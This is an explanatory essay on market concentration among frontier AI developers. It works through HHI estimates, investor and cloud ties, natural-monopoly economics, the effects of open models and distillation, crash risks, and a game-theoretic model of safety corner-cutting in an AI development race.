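# Market concentration among frontier AI developers and its governance implications

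## Who are the frontier AI developers, and how concentrated is their market?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its main product is the foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The developer and its customers can adapt this model to many uses, from answering questions to writing software. Five American companies are usually counted as frontier developers: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini, built by its DeepMind division), Meta, and xAI (Grok), which is now part of SpaceX. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them, largely through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run the models.

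As in any market with few sellers, customers may pay too much and newcomers may be unable to enter. The developers also test their own systems, watch how people use them, and keep most of the results private. A government that wants to know what the most capable models can do, or what harm they have done, therefore has to get much of the evidence from the companies that sell them. However, how concentrated the market is depends heavily on what one counts, and the companies invest in and supply one another so much that even the count of five is less certain than it seems.

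### From chips to chatbots

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the answer depends on four layers of supply. The person sees only the application, such as a chat window or a coding tool, which passes the text to a foundation model. The model runs in a data centre, usually owned by a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. The data centre uses specialised chips, and Nvidia designs most of those sold on the open market. Training a model takes months on the same kinds of chips and data centres before customers can use it.

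Vertical integration means that one firm controls successive layers of this chain. Google is the clearest case. It designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains Gemini and sells products built on it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of the chips it designs itself. At the other extreme are OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which owns more than a small part of the hardware it uses, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its chip data. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents chiefly from Amazon and Google. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of its computing power.

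The upper layers have few sellers. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors at 90 per cent and the combined share of the three largest cloud providers at 74 per cent. Both figures are for 2023 and may be out of date, and the first excludes Google's own chips because they are not graphics processors. More recent figures from Epoch AI measure who owns the chips. It calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. It estimated that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

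Nvidia's customer base is also concentrated. Its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures used in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. This gives them some bargaining power, which a startup that needs a few thousand processors lacks. Google and Amazon have more because they also design their own chips.

### Market power and the three rules of competition law

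Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. The two often go together, but a market with only two firms can have strong price competition, and each firm in a market of ten can have customers who find it too hard to leave. It therefore also matters whether a market is contestable, meaning that entry and switching are easy enough for outsiders to displace the leaders. The OECD treats contestability over time as the critical issue for AI, ahead of market shares at any one moment, and looks for low switching costs, little gatekeeping and no exclusion of rivals.

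Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, works through three rules. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade, of which price-fixing is the clearest example. Section 2 forbids a firm to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting rivals out, but allows a monopoly won with a better product. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars acquisitions, including purchases of shares, that may substantially lessen competition. European Union law has close counterparts to all three. None of these rules makes concentration itself unlawful, so a high score on the index below is not evidence of wrongdoing.

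### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists and competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms, with the shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist has a 100 per cent share, so its market scores 100² = 10,000. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index squares shares so that large firms count for much more than small ones, which also means the error is modest when data on small firms are missing. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 in the four-firm example.

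Anthropic is the only frontier developer with reasonably good public revenue figures, because it had to file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the autumn of 2026 before listing its shares that November. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). OpenAI is still private. An unnamed person familiar with an investor call told Bloomberg that its revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Neither figure should be treated as audited. US rules require a filing like Anthropic's to include audited annual accounts, but not audited quarterly ones, and Anthropic's annual accounts cover years when it was much smaller. Its revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 totalled $5.0 billion,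 less than half its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

With those caveats, the two companies' combined revenue for the quarter was $26.96 billion, of which Anthropic earned 62.9 per cent and OpenAI 37.1 per cent.

HHI = 62.9² + 37.1² = 3,956 + 1,376 ≈ 5,330

The obvious trouble is that this market contains only two firms. It leaves out the Chinese developers, and it leaves out Google, Meta and xAI, whose model revenue is part of the accounts of much larger businesses. If Google earned exactly as much from its models as OpenAI did (a supposition, not an estimate), the index would drop to about 3,570. One can also turn the problem round and ask how much the missing firms would have to earn before the conclusion changed. If their combined revenue is R billion dollars, Anthropic and OpenAI alone still contribute

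10,000 × (16.96² + 10²) / (26.96 + R)²

to the index. That falls below 1,800, the line that US merger authorities draw for a highly concentrated market, only when R is above about 19.4. The others would have to earn more than $19 billion in the quarter, nearly twice OpenAI's revenue, and spread it thinly among many firms. I.e. the missing data could lower the score a great deal without necessarily changing the verdict.

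Differences in accounting can change which firm appears larger, but they barely affect the measure of concentration. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The effect could be large, since sales through cloud marketplaces made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported from the final prospectus in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. If we assume, unrealistically, that Anthropic kept nothing from those sales, its quarterly revenue would fall to about $9.5 billion and OpenAI would be the larger firm. Even then, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would fall only to about 5,000, the lowest possible value for a market of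 two firms.

Run rates, which project about a month of recent revenue over a full year, lead to a similar result but are even less reliable. Anthropic's was $71 billion at the end of September. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* gave two figures for OpenAI at the same date, about $50 billion from the company's talk with investors and $70 billion from another report. The index is roughly 5,150 with the lower figure and 5,000 with the higher.

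### The same industry by other yardsticks

The index changes much more when the market is defined differently, for example by number of chatbot users. In December 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) listed 800 million monthly users for OpenAI and 20 million for Anthropic. OpenAI had 97.6 per cent of the two firms' combined users, which gives an index of about 9,520, close to monopoly. Including Gemini and Meta's assistant would lower it a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic look nearly equal by revenue because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which pay far more per user.

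*Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (The Tech Portal, 2025) put Anthropic's share of business use at 32 per cent, OpenAI's at 25 and Google's at 20. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, of 2,049. Unnamed firms hold the other 23 per cent. None of them can be larger than Google, so they add at most 409 points, for a maximum of 2,458. The outlet gave no source for the shares, but they match a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm with a stake in Anthropic, so some caution is in order.

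Computing power gives the lowest concentration scores of any measure, and it shows most clearly how much the scores depend on what counts as the market. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all five leading American developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI has 12.5 per cent and the other four split 37.5 per cent equally, the five together add about 510 to the index, which would suggest a market that is not concentrated. But much of the remaining computing power is not used to train frontier models. If the market includes only the five developers' own computing power, each share doubles, which quadruples their total to about 2,030.

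| Market | Date | Shares used | HHI | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI only | Q3 2026 | 62.9, 37.1 | about 5,330 | The Business Times; The Straits Times |
| Monthly users, the same two firms | Dec 2025 | 97.6, 2.4 | about 9,520 | Asianet Newsable |
| Use by businesses | 2025 | 32, 25, 20, rest unnamed | 2,049 to 2,458 | The Tech Portal |
| Computing power used, as a share of the world's | end of 2025 | five developers, 50 together | about 510 from the five | Epoch AI |
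| Computing power used, five developers only | end of 2025 | the same, doubled | about 2,030 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power owned | Q4 2025 | five owners, 71 together | at least 1,008 | Epoch AI |
| Cloud services | 2023 | three providers, 74 together | at least 1,825 | OECD |
| Graphics processors | 2023 | Nvidia 90 | at least 8,100 | OECD |

The "at least" figures assume that the named firms are equal in size, which gives the smallest possible sum of squares, and that everyone else is negligible. The true value for the computing power that firms own must be somewhat higher, since Google owns more than the others.

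These numbers can be compared with the thresholds in the Merger Guidelines that the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in December 2023 and that the agencies' new leaders kept in February 2025. The guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal, unless the companies can rebut the presumption, if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either takes place in a highly concentrated market or gives the merged firm a share above 30 per cent. When two firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, so a firm with 10 per cent that buys one with 5 per cent raises it by 100. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500, which would have made the business-use market above only moderately concentrated. The market exceeds the current threshold on most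 of the definitions in the table, sometimes by a wide margin, but a company under investigation would have good reason to define the market as the world's computing power, and a regulator would have good reason to reject that definition.

### How often the leaders change

The HHI measures concentration at a single point in time, so it can change little even when the market leader changes. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times its level a year earlier, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), while OpenAI's had nearly tripled. Working backwards from these figures gives OpenAI about 70 per cent of the pair's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and Anthropic about 30 per cent. A year later their positions had almost reversed, but the HHI had fallen only from about 5,800 to 5,330.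 Anthropic's lead may not last. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had returned to an operating loss. OpenAI cut its prices sharply and grew faster for a while, though its run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

The OECD's brief has the broadest evidence on concentration among AI developers. Its economists counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active models that take in and produce text rose from 22 to 453. The economists also traced the "AI economic frontier", their term for the models that offer each level of quality at the lowest price. Three years ago, two developers had a model on that frontier. Eight do now, including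 large technology companies and newer specialists from the United States and China. A place on the frontier lasts only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year.

Firms with secure market power don't usually halve their prices every year, so this is evidence of competition. The evidence is weaker for the most capable models, because the economic frontier also includes cheap models of middling quality. Even with eight developers on the frontier of price and performance, there may be only three or four at the frontier of capability, which is the one that matters for the most dangerous uses. The figure of 47 includes every follower. The price per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge) also differs from the price of completing a task. The OECD notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks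 in many steps, use far more tokens per task, so a customer's bill may rise while the price index falls.

The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic" but also describes its leadership as highly contested. It expects the structural risks from control of chips and data, first-mover advantages, and vertical integration to grow. It also lists selective access to the best models as a risk, because a developer that lets only some companies use its strongest model can tilt competition in the markets where those companies operate. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, only to organisations that it has vetted for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Such a restriction may be a sensible safety measure, but it also lets the developer choose who gets the advantage.

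### Investors, landlords and rivals

Contracts between the companies make it doubtful that they are independent competitors, as all of the calculations above assume. The FTC had unusual access to those contracts because in January 2024 it ordered five companies to explain three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without opening a case. The staff published their findings a year later in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then the publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google.

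The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity in the developers and some rights to share in their revenue. They also had, to varying degrees, consultation rights, control, and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services, which the staff called circular spending. In a hypothetical $4 billion investment, the developer might have to spend $3 billion on the investor's cloud. That $3 billion would return to the investor as sales, so the investor would risk much less than $4 billion, and the developer would receive something closer to a prepaid cloud account than to cash.

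The partnerships also let the cloud companies obtain intellectual property from the developers, along with data on model performance, finances and customer use. The partners could place engineers inside each other's companies, and they planned chips together. In return, the developers got discounted computing power. FTC staff identified three risks. Cloud companies might restrict computing power for developers that were not their partners; contractual and technical ties might make it hard for a developer to switch providers; and the cloud companies, all of which build their own models, might use what they learned to compete with their partners. The staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and they warned that not every term applied to every partnership. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented in part in the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner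 Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025).

The sums have since grown much larger. Lichtenberg found in Anthropic's final prospectus that Amazon would hold 14.6 per cent of the company after the listing and Google 13.4 per cent, and that Amazon could reach 23.6 per cent if it converted all of its notes into shares. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Observer's account of the November filing, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, total $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. These are very large commitments for a company with a run rate of $81 billion.

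Suppliers other than those two investors also hold stakes in frontier developers. Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion to a private sale of Anthropic shares alongside its listing, and Microsoft, AMD and other suppliers also joined the sale, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Nvidia and Microsoft have also invested in OpenAI. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held roughly 27 per cent of the company, a stake that later funding rounds will have diluted. Of Anthropic's four American rivals at the frontier, Google is a large shareholder in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, also rents computing power to it.

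The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop worked out the standard correction for ownership alone in 2000. If one firm holds a passive share β of a rival's profits, and the two have market shares a and b, the concentration index rises by β × a × b, because a firm competes less fiercely for customers when it keeps part of the profit on those it loses. With the business-use shares from 2025, Google's stake in Anthropic adds 0.134 × 20 × 32, or about 86 points. By this measure the stake is not trivial, but its effect is just short of the 100 points that would concern a merger authority and far below the 1,280 that a full merger would add. The shares that Amazon and Google hold carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters.

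The correction leaves out supply, distribution and information, which seem to me more important than what it captures. Google can affect Anthropic without voting rights. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors in which they have invested, and that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" on their platforms. It describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors all at once.

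Without the cloud companies' money, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have grown large enough to challenge Google, and a market with two dependent challengers is probably better for customers than one with none. Anthropic also buys from several providers, so it could shift to another if one imposed worse terms, at least once its existing commitments run down. Cloud companies also have a reason to offer their customers many models, not only their own. Even so, the two developers are less independent than a simple count of firms implies. If advanced chips run short, for example, Google has to decide how many go to its own Gemini models and how many to Anthropic's Claude.

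## Why are there so few frontier developers, and could more enter?

Developers accepted such close ties with cloud companies because a frontier model costs so much before it earns anything. The standard explanation for why so few developers exist also starts from that cost. Jai Vipra, a technology-policy researcher, and the economist Anton Korinek first gave this explanation in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) and revised it in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). They argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it at lower total cost than two or more could.

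### The natural-monopoly argument

A developer pays for pre-training, the long computation that produces the foundation model, before it has any customers. It then pays a smaller sum for fine-tuning, the further training that fits the model to a particular use, and a little per answer for inference, the computation that produces each answer. Pre-training costs the same however many questions the model answers, so there are economies of scale: the average cost of an answer falls as use grows. There are also economies of scope, because one developer can fine-tune a single model for coding, copyediting and health advice far more cheaply than three firms could each train a model for one of those uses.

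Suppose that training costs $10 billion, that each unit of use costs $2, and that customers want 5 billion units during the year before the model is out of date. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost per unit and q the number of units a firm sells, its average cost is

AC = F/q + c

One firm serving the whole market has an average cost of 10/5 + 2 = $4 per unit. If two firms split the market equally, each sells 2.5 billion units at an average cost of 10/2.5 + 2 = $6. Total cost rises from $20 billion to $30 billion because each firm has to pay for its own $10 billion training run.

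These costs can leave the market with one seller if the two firms sell identical products and compete on price. Each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above $2, because it has already spent its training money and any sale above $2 recovers some of it. The price falls towards $2, neither firm recovers its $10 billion, and eventually one gives up. The survivor needs $4 to break even but can charge more. A newcomer could try to undercut it, but would have to spend $10 billion first, knowing that the survivor could then cut its price almost to $2. Korinek and Vipra thought in November 2024 that competition was already close to this kind of price war, with the leading developers barely covering the cost of inference.

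Anthropic's accounts are a rough test of whether frontier AI development has economies of scale. In the first half of 2025, the company spent 88 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue, and at least $1.03 on computing for training, research and internal use, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A year later, when revenue was 14 times as large, the two costs had fallen to 15 cents and 36 cents per dollar of revenue. The drop is consistent with economies of scale, although revenue is an imperfect measure of output and the split between research and other computing is partly an estimate.

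However, the "fixed" cost rose, with Anthropic's spending on research computing increasing about fivefold in that year. The economist John Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost: when firms compete by spending more on quality, a bigger market leads to bigger budgets and does not necessarily make room for more firms. If M is what all customters together pay above the cost of serving them, and F is what one firm must spend to stay at the frontier, then at most M/F firms can break even. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier training roughly triples each year. If F grew at that rate and M only doubled each year, a market with room for six firms would have room for four a year later and two the year after. Recently M has probably kept up with F, given how fast the developers' revenue has grown. Korinek and Vipra left open whether M or F would grow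 faster in the long run, and I don't think anyone can say much more now.

### What the example leaves out

Developers' models differ, unlike the identical products in the example, and customers may value having a choice. A second training run adds $10 billion to the cost of 5 billion units, or $2 per unit, so two different models are worth having if customers value the choice at more than $2 per unit on average.

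It also assumes that one firm can serve everyone at $2 per unit. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and that the short-term computing power it buys when demand exceeds its supply usually costs more per unit. Suppose a firm can serve only 3 billion units at $2 and has to pay $7 for each of the rest. Serving all 5 billion units then costs 10 + 6 + 14 = $30 billion, the same as two firms would spend, so the monopolist has no cost advantage. The shortage may end, which would restore the advantage of scale.

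Frontier models become obsolete quickly. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old. A newcomer with a better model therefore doesn't have to wait years for customers to replace an old one. But it has to pay for entry again with each new generation, and every developer has less time to recover its costs. If the model in the example were sold for only six months, even a monopolist would have an average cost of $6.

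The record since 2023 fits this messier picture better than the simple example. When Vipra and Korinek first wrote about the market, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' votes. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the frontier was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough, though few entrants have Musk's resources. Meanwhile, some smaller developers dropped out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played a large part in all three deals.

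### Chips, data, people and ownership

There is good evidence that chips and power are scarce. Anthropic orders computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, and some of its contracts run into the 2030s, so a newcomer has to compete with customers who have already reserved much of the supply. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that spending on American data centres would reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of national output a year, according to Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*. Spending on the railroads between 1870 and 1890 was 2.24 per cent a year. It is much less clear that the leaders buy capacity to keep it from others. High prices have also attracted new suppliers. Tom's Hardware lists contracts worth up to about $86 billion between Anthropic and two specialist providers, Nscale and Lambda.

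Training data has become harder for latecomers to obtain. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawlers by 2024, so a new developer can't freely collect text that the early ones could. Google, Meta and xAI can also train on material from their own platforms. Developers can partly replace human text with model-generated text, but that takes more computing power.

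Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe a feedback loop that helped the large internet platforms: more users gave them more data, which improved the product and attracted more users. The idea that this loop will decide the market for language models is still conjecture. Korinek and Vipra say that user data are not the main source of improvement in these models, and that one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans's result that data can favour the firm that is behind if each additional batch is worth sufficiently less than the one before.

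Skilled researchers are scarce too, and they tend to go where the computing power is. The share of new American AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022. A newcomer usually has to pay a premium to hire people away from the leading developers. But a small group of the right people can sometimes overcome this barrier by leaving a leading developer to start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

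Vertical integration adds to these advantages. Unlike cloud providers such as Oracle and CoreWeave, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have access to data, skilled staff and routes to customers, according to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*. An integrated firm could charge less because it doesn't pay another company's profit margin on chips and cloud services. It could also push its own models through its office software or refuse rivals computing power, though the FTC staff listed the exclusion of rivals only as a risk.

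### AI that speeds up its developer's own research

Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop". A developer with better models can use them to write code and run experiments, so it builds the next model sooner than its competitors and its lead grows. They add that this happens only if further progress does not become difficult too quickly.

A formula shows why the condition matters. Let A be the quality of a developer's best internal model. Suppose that better models speed up research in proportion to Aᵃ, while the remaining problems slow it down in proportion to Aᵈ. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(a − d). If a leader's model is twice as good as its follower's and a − d is 0.5, the leader improves about 1.4 times as fast and pulls away. If a − d is −0.5, the leader improves about 0.7 times as fast and the follower catches up. Nobody knows which case applies,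 and the answer may change as models take over more of the research.

Anthropic seems to be betting on using its own AI models to build new ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop" in this way as the core of the company's business plan, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The filing also discusses the dangers of this approach, but AI cannot yet improve itself without people, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These are the company's own expectations, and a company selling shares has reasons to describe its future this way.

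No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, according to TechCentral.ie. This suggests that the loop is not yet strong, because a strong loop should make one developer's lead grow longer. One reason may be that when a developer sells its best model, its rivals' employees can buy it too. The loop favours the leader most when it keeps its best models for itself or for selected customers. The present evidence comes mostly from models on general sale, so it could miss an advantage building up inside a company.

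### Does catching up discipline the leaders?

Open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by TechCentral.ie. This limits what a leading developer can charge, because a customer will pay no more than the price of the open model plus the value of being four months ahead. That value is close to zero for summarising emails but could be very large for finding a flaw in a bank's software before a criminal does. Even if the lag stays at four months, the gap in capability can grow, because the leaders improve more in that time when progress is faster.

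On Vercel, a platform through which software developers send requests to many different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Those shares imply that customers paid at least about twice as much for the same amount of text from Anthropic as from open models. Customers moved much of their work to cheaper models but kept paying a premium for some of it. Vercel's customers are unusually free to switch, so the premium may be larger elsewhere.

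Anthropic's margins are further evidence of this. While the price of a given level of performance fell sharply, the share of revenue that Anthropic had left after serving customers rose from 12 to 85 per cent. It cut the price of its Opus model by 20 per cent in September 2026 but said it had preserved its margins. Competition from developers behind the frontier has clearly made older capabilities cheap, but it seems to have had much less effect on profits from the newest ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a shortage of computing power can keep prices high even among strong competitors, and the margin also has to pay for research.

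Matching what the best model could do a year ago gets cheaper each year, which is why there are so many followers, but the cost of building the best model keeps rising. Korinek and Vipra put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. The larger figure covers much more than a single training run, but a company with $130 million clearly can no longer compete at the frontier.

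Followers can also learn directly from the leaders through distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca, an early open model trained on a closed model's outputs. Distillation makes it cheaper to follow, but it may also make it harder for a leader to recover its training costs. If the leader in the earlier example has only four months before a copy takes its customers, it sells about 1.67 billion units in that time and has to recover $6 of training cost on each. It therefore needs a price of $8, where a monopolist with a full year needed $4. Fewer firms will take that risk, so easy copying can bring many followers into the market and still leave fewer firms at the frontier.

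Sources disagree about how easily customers can switch. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's computing bills are fixed but its customers can leave at any time, and the movement at Vercel took only four months. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that switching costs last much longer than a lead on benchmarks. Large customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and release their software, so they can't replace it just by choosing another model. Ordinary users may also stay with what they know, a habit that INET's *Neural Network Effects* counts among the forces towards concentration. Both sides may be right about different customers. If so, newcomers should find it easier to win individual requests than the large contracts that could pay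 for a frontier model.

The supply of open models is also not guaranteed. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it had started late and couldn't compete at the frontier, and partly because it made its money from advertising. A company that catches up has less reason to give its models away. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* similarly criticizes internet platforms for growing by being open and then closing their systems to others.

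### How long will the competition last?

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is fairly relaxed about competition among the developers themselves. In August 2026 he called it "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw more danger in chips, energy and construction, where an existing monopoly could squeeze the developers or a company could buy control of something they all need. Asked whether four or five major developers were enough, he declined to give a number but said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling.

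Ferguson's description of the present is hard to dispute, but his optimism depends on the competition lasting, and a fierce price war can also be an early stage of monopoly. Korinek and Vipra note that many internet platforms went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before most firms failed and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes the discounts of up to 75 per cent that developers offered in the summer of 2026 as a bet on the same outcome. Frequent releases and low prices are therefore consistent with both lasting competition and eventual monopoly. A better test would be whether new firms still reach the frontier after investors stop paying for losses.

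The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton have modelled the harm that market power in AI could do. In one hypothetical case, a company pays a worker $100 for a task that a model can do for $20 of computing. If several developers compete, the price falls towards $20, and the company's customers may eventually get much of the $80 saving. A single developer could charge $95. The company would still replace the worker, who would lose just as much, but nearly all of the saving would go to the developer. Ferguson's evidence doesn't rule this out, because it concerns competition today, while the harm depends on what the remaining developers could charge if most were gone.

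Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railroads could leave fewer frontier developers by letting dominant firms absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay for computing power years in advance and, unlike Google, Amazon and Microsoft, neither has an advertising or cloud business to support it if sales fall. By late November 2026, chip shares were about 40 per cent below their June peak and Anthropic's shares had fallen below their listing price, according to *Off the Rails* (2026), from the investor newsletter Fat Tail Daily, although a few bad weeks in the stock market do not amount to a bust.

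A crash might not go so smoothly for the largest firms. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, according to Mowshowitz. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, so the money would cover about 15 months of them even if Anthropic sold nothing. Its contract with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing power can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The cloud companies would suffer too. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) notes that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its profits in the first quarter of 2026. In a crash, that gain would become a loss just as developers stopped spending what they had promised. Chips and data centres would also become cheap, which would greatly help a newcomer with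 money. But few newcomers would have money in a crash, and a struggling developer would probably turn first to the companies that already supply it and own part of it, which for Anthropic are Google and Amazon.

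## Does having few developers make AI safer or more dangerous?

If a crash left only two or three independent developers at the frontier, customers would probably pay more. The public might still be safer, because a developer with fewer rivals has less reason to rush. Most support for this argument comes from mathematical models of a race. The argument against it is that it's risky for everyone to depend on the same few systems and for a few people to control them.

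### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

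Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster, but the team runs that risk only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

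se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

When this formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams, 67 per cent for three and 80 per cent for five. A single team takes full precautions because it has no competitors, so adding a second team increases the risk more than adding the next three combined.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each has less reason to be careful. Cutting a corner improves a team's chances of winning by ε/µ however many rivals it has, but a team in a crowded race will probably lose before it finishes its AI, so it worries less about that AI's faults.

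The result also depends on how much speed a team gains by cutting safety. If µ is 2 instead of 1, capability matters more relative to corner-cutting. Two teams then take full precautions, while five still face a 60 per cent risk. Halving the enmity between teams has the same effect.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. Its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is that lead. The average lead among n teams is µ/(n + 1), so with µ = 1 and e = 1 the risk is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

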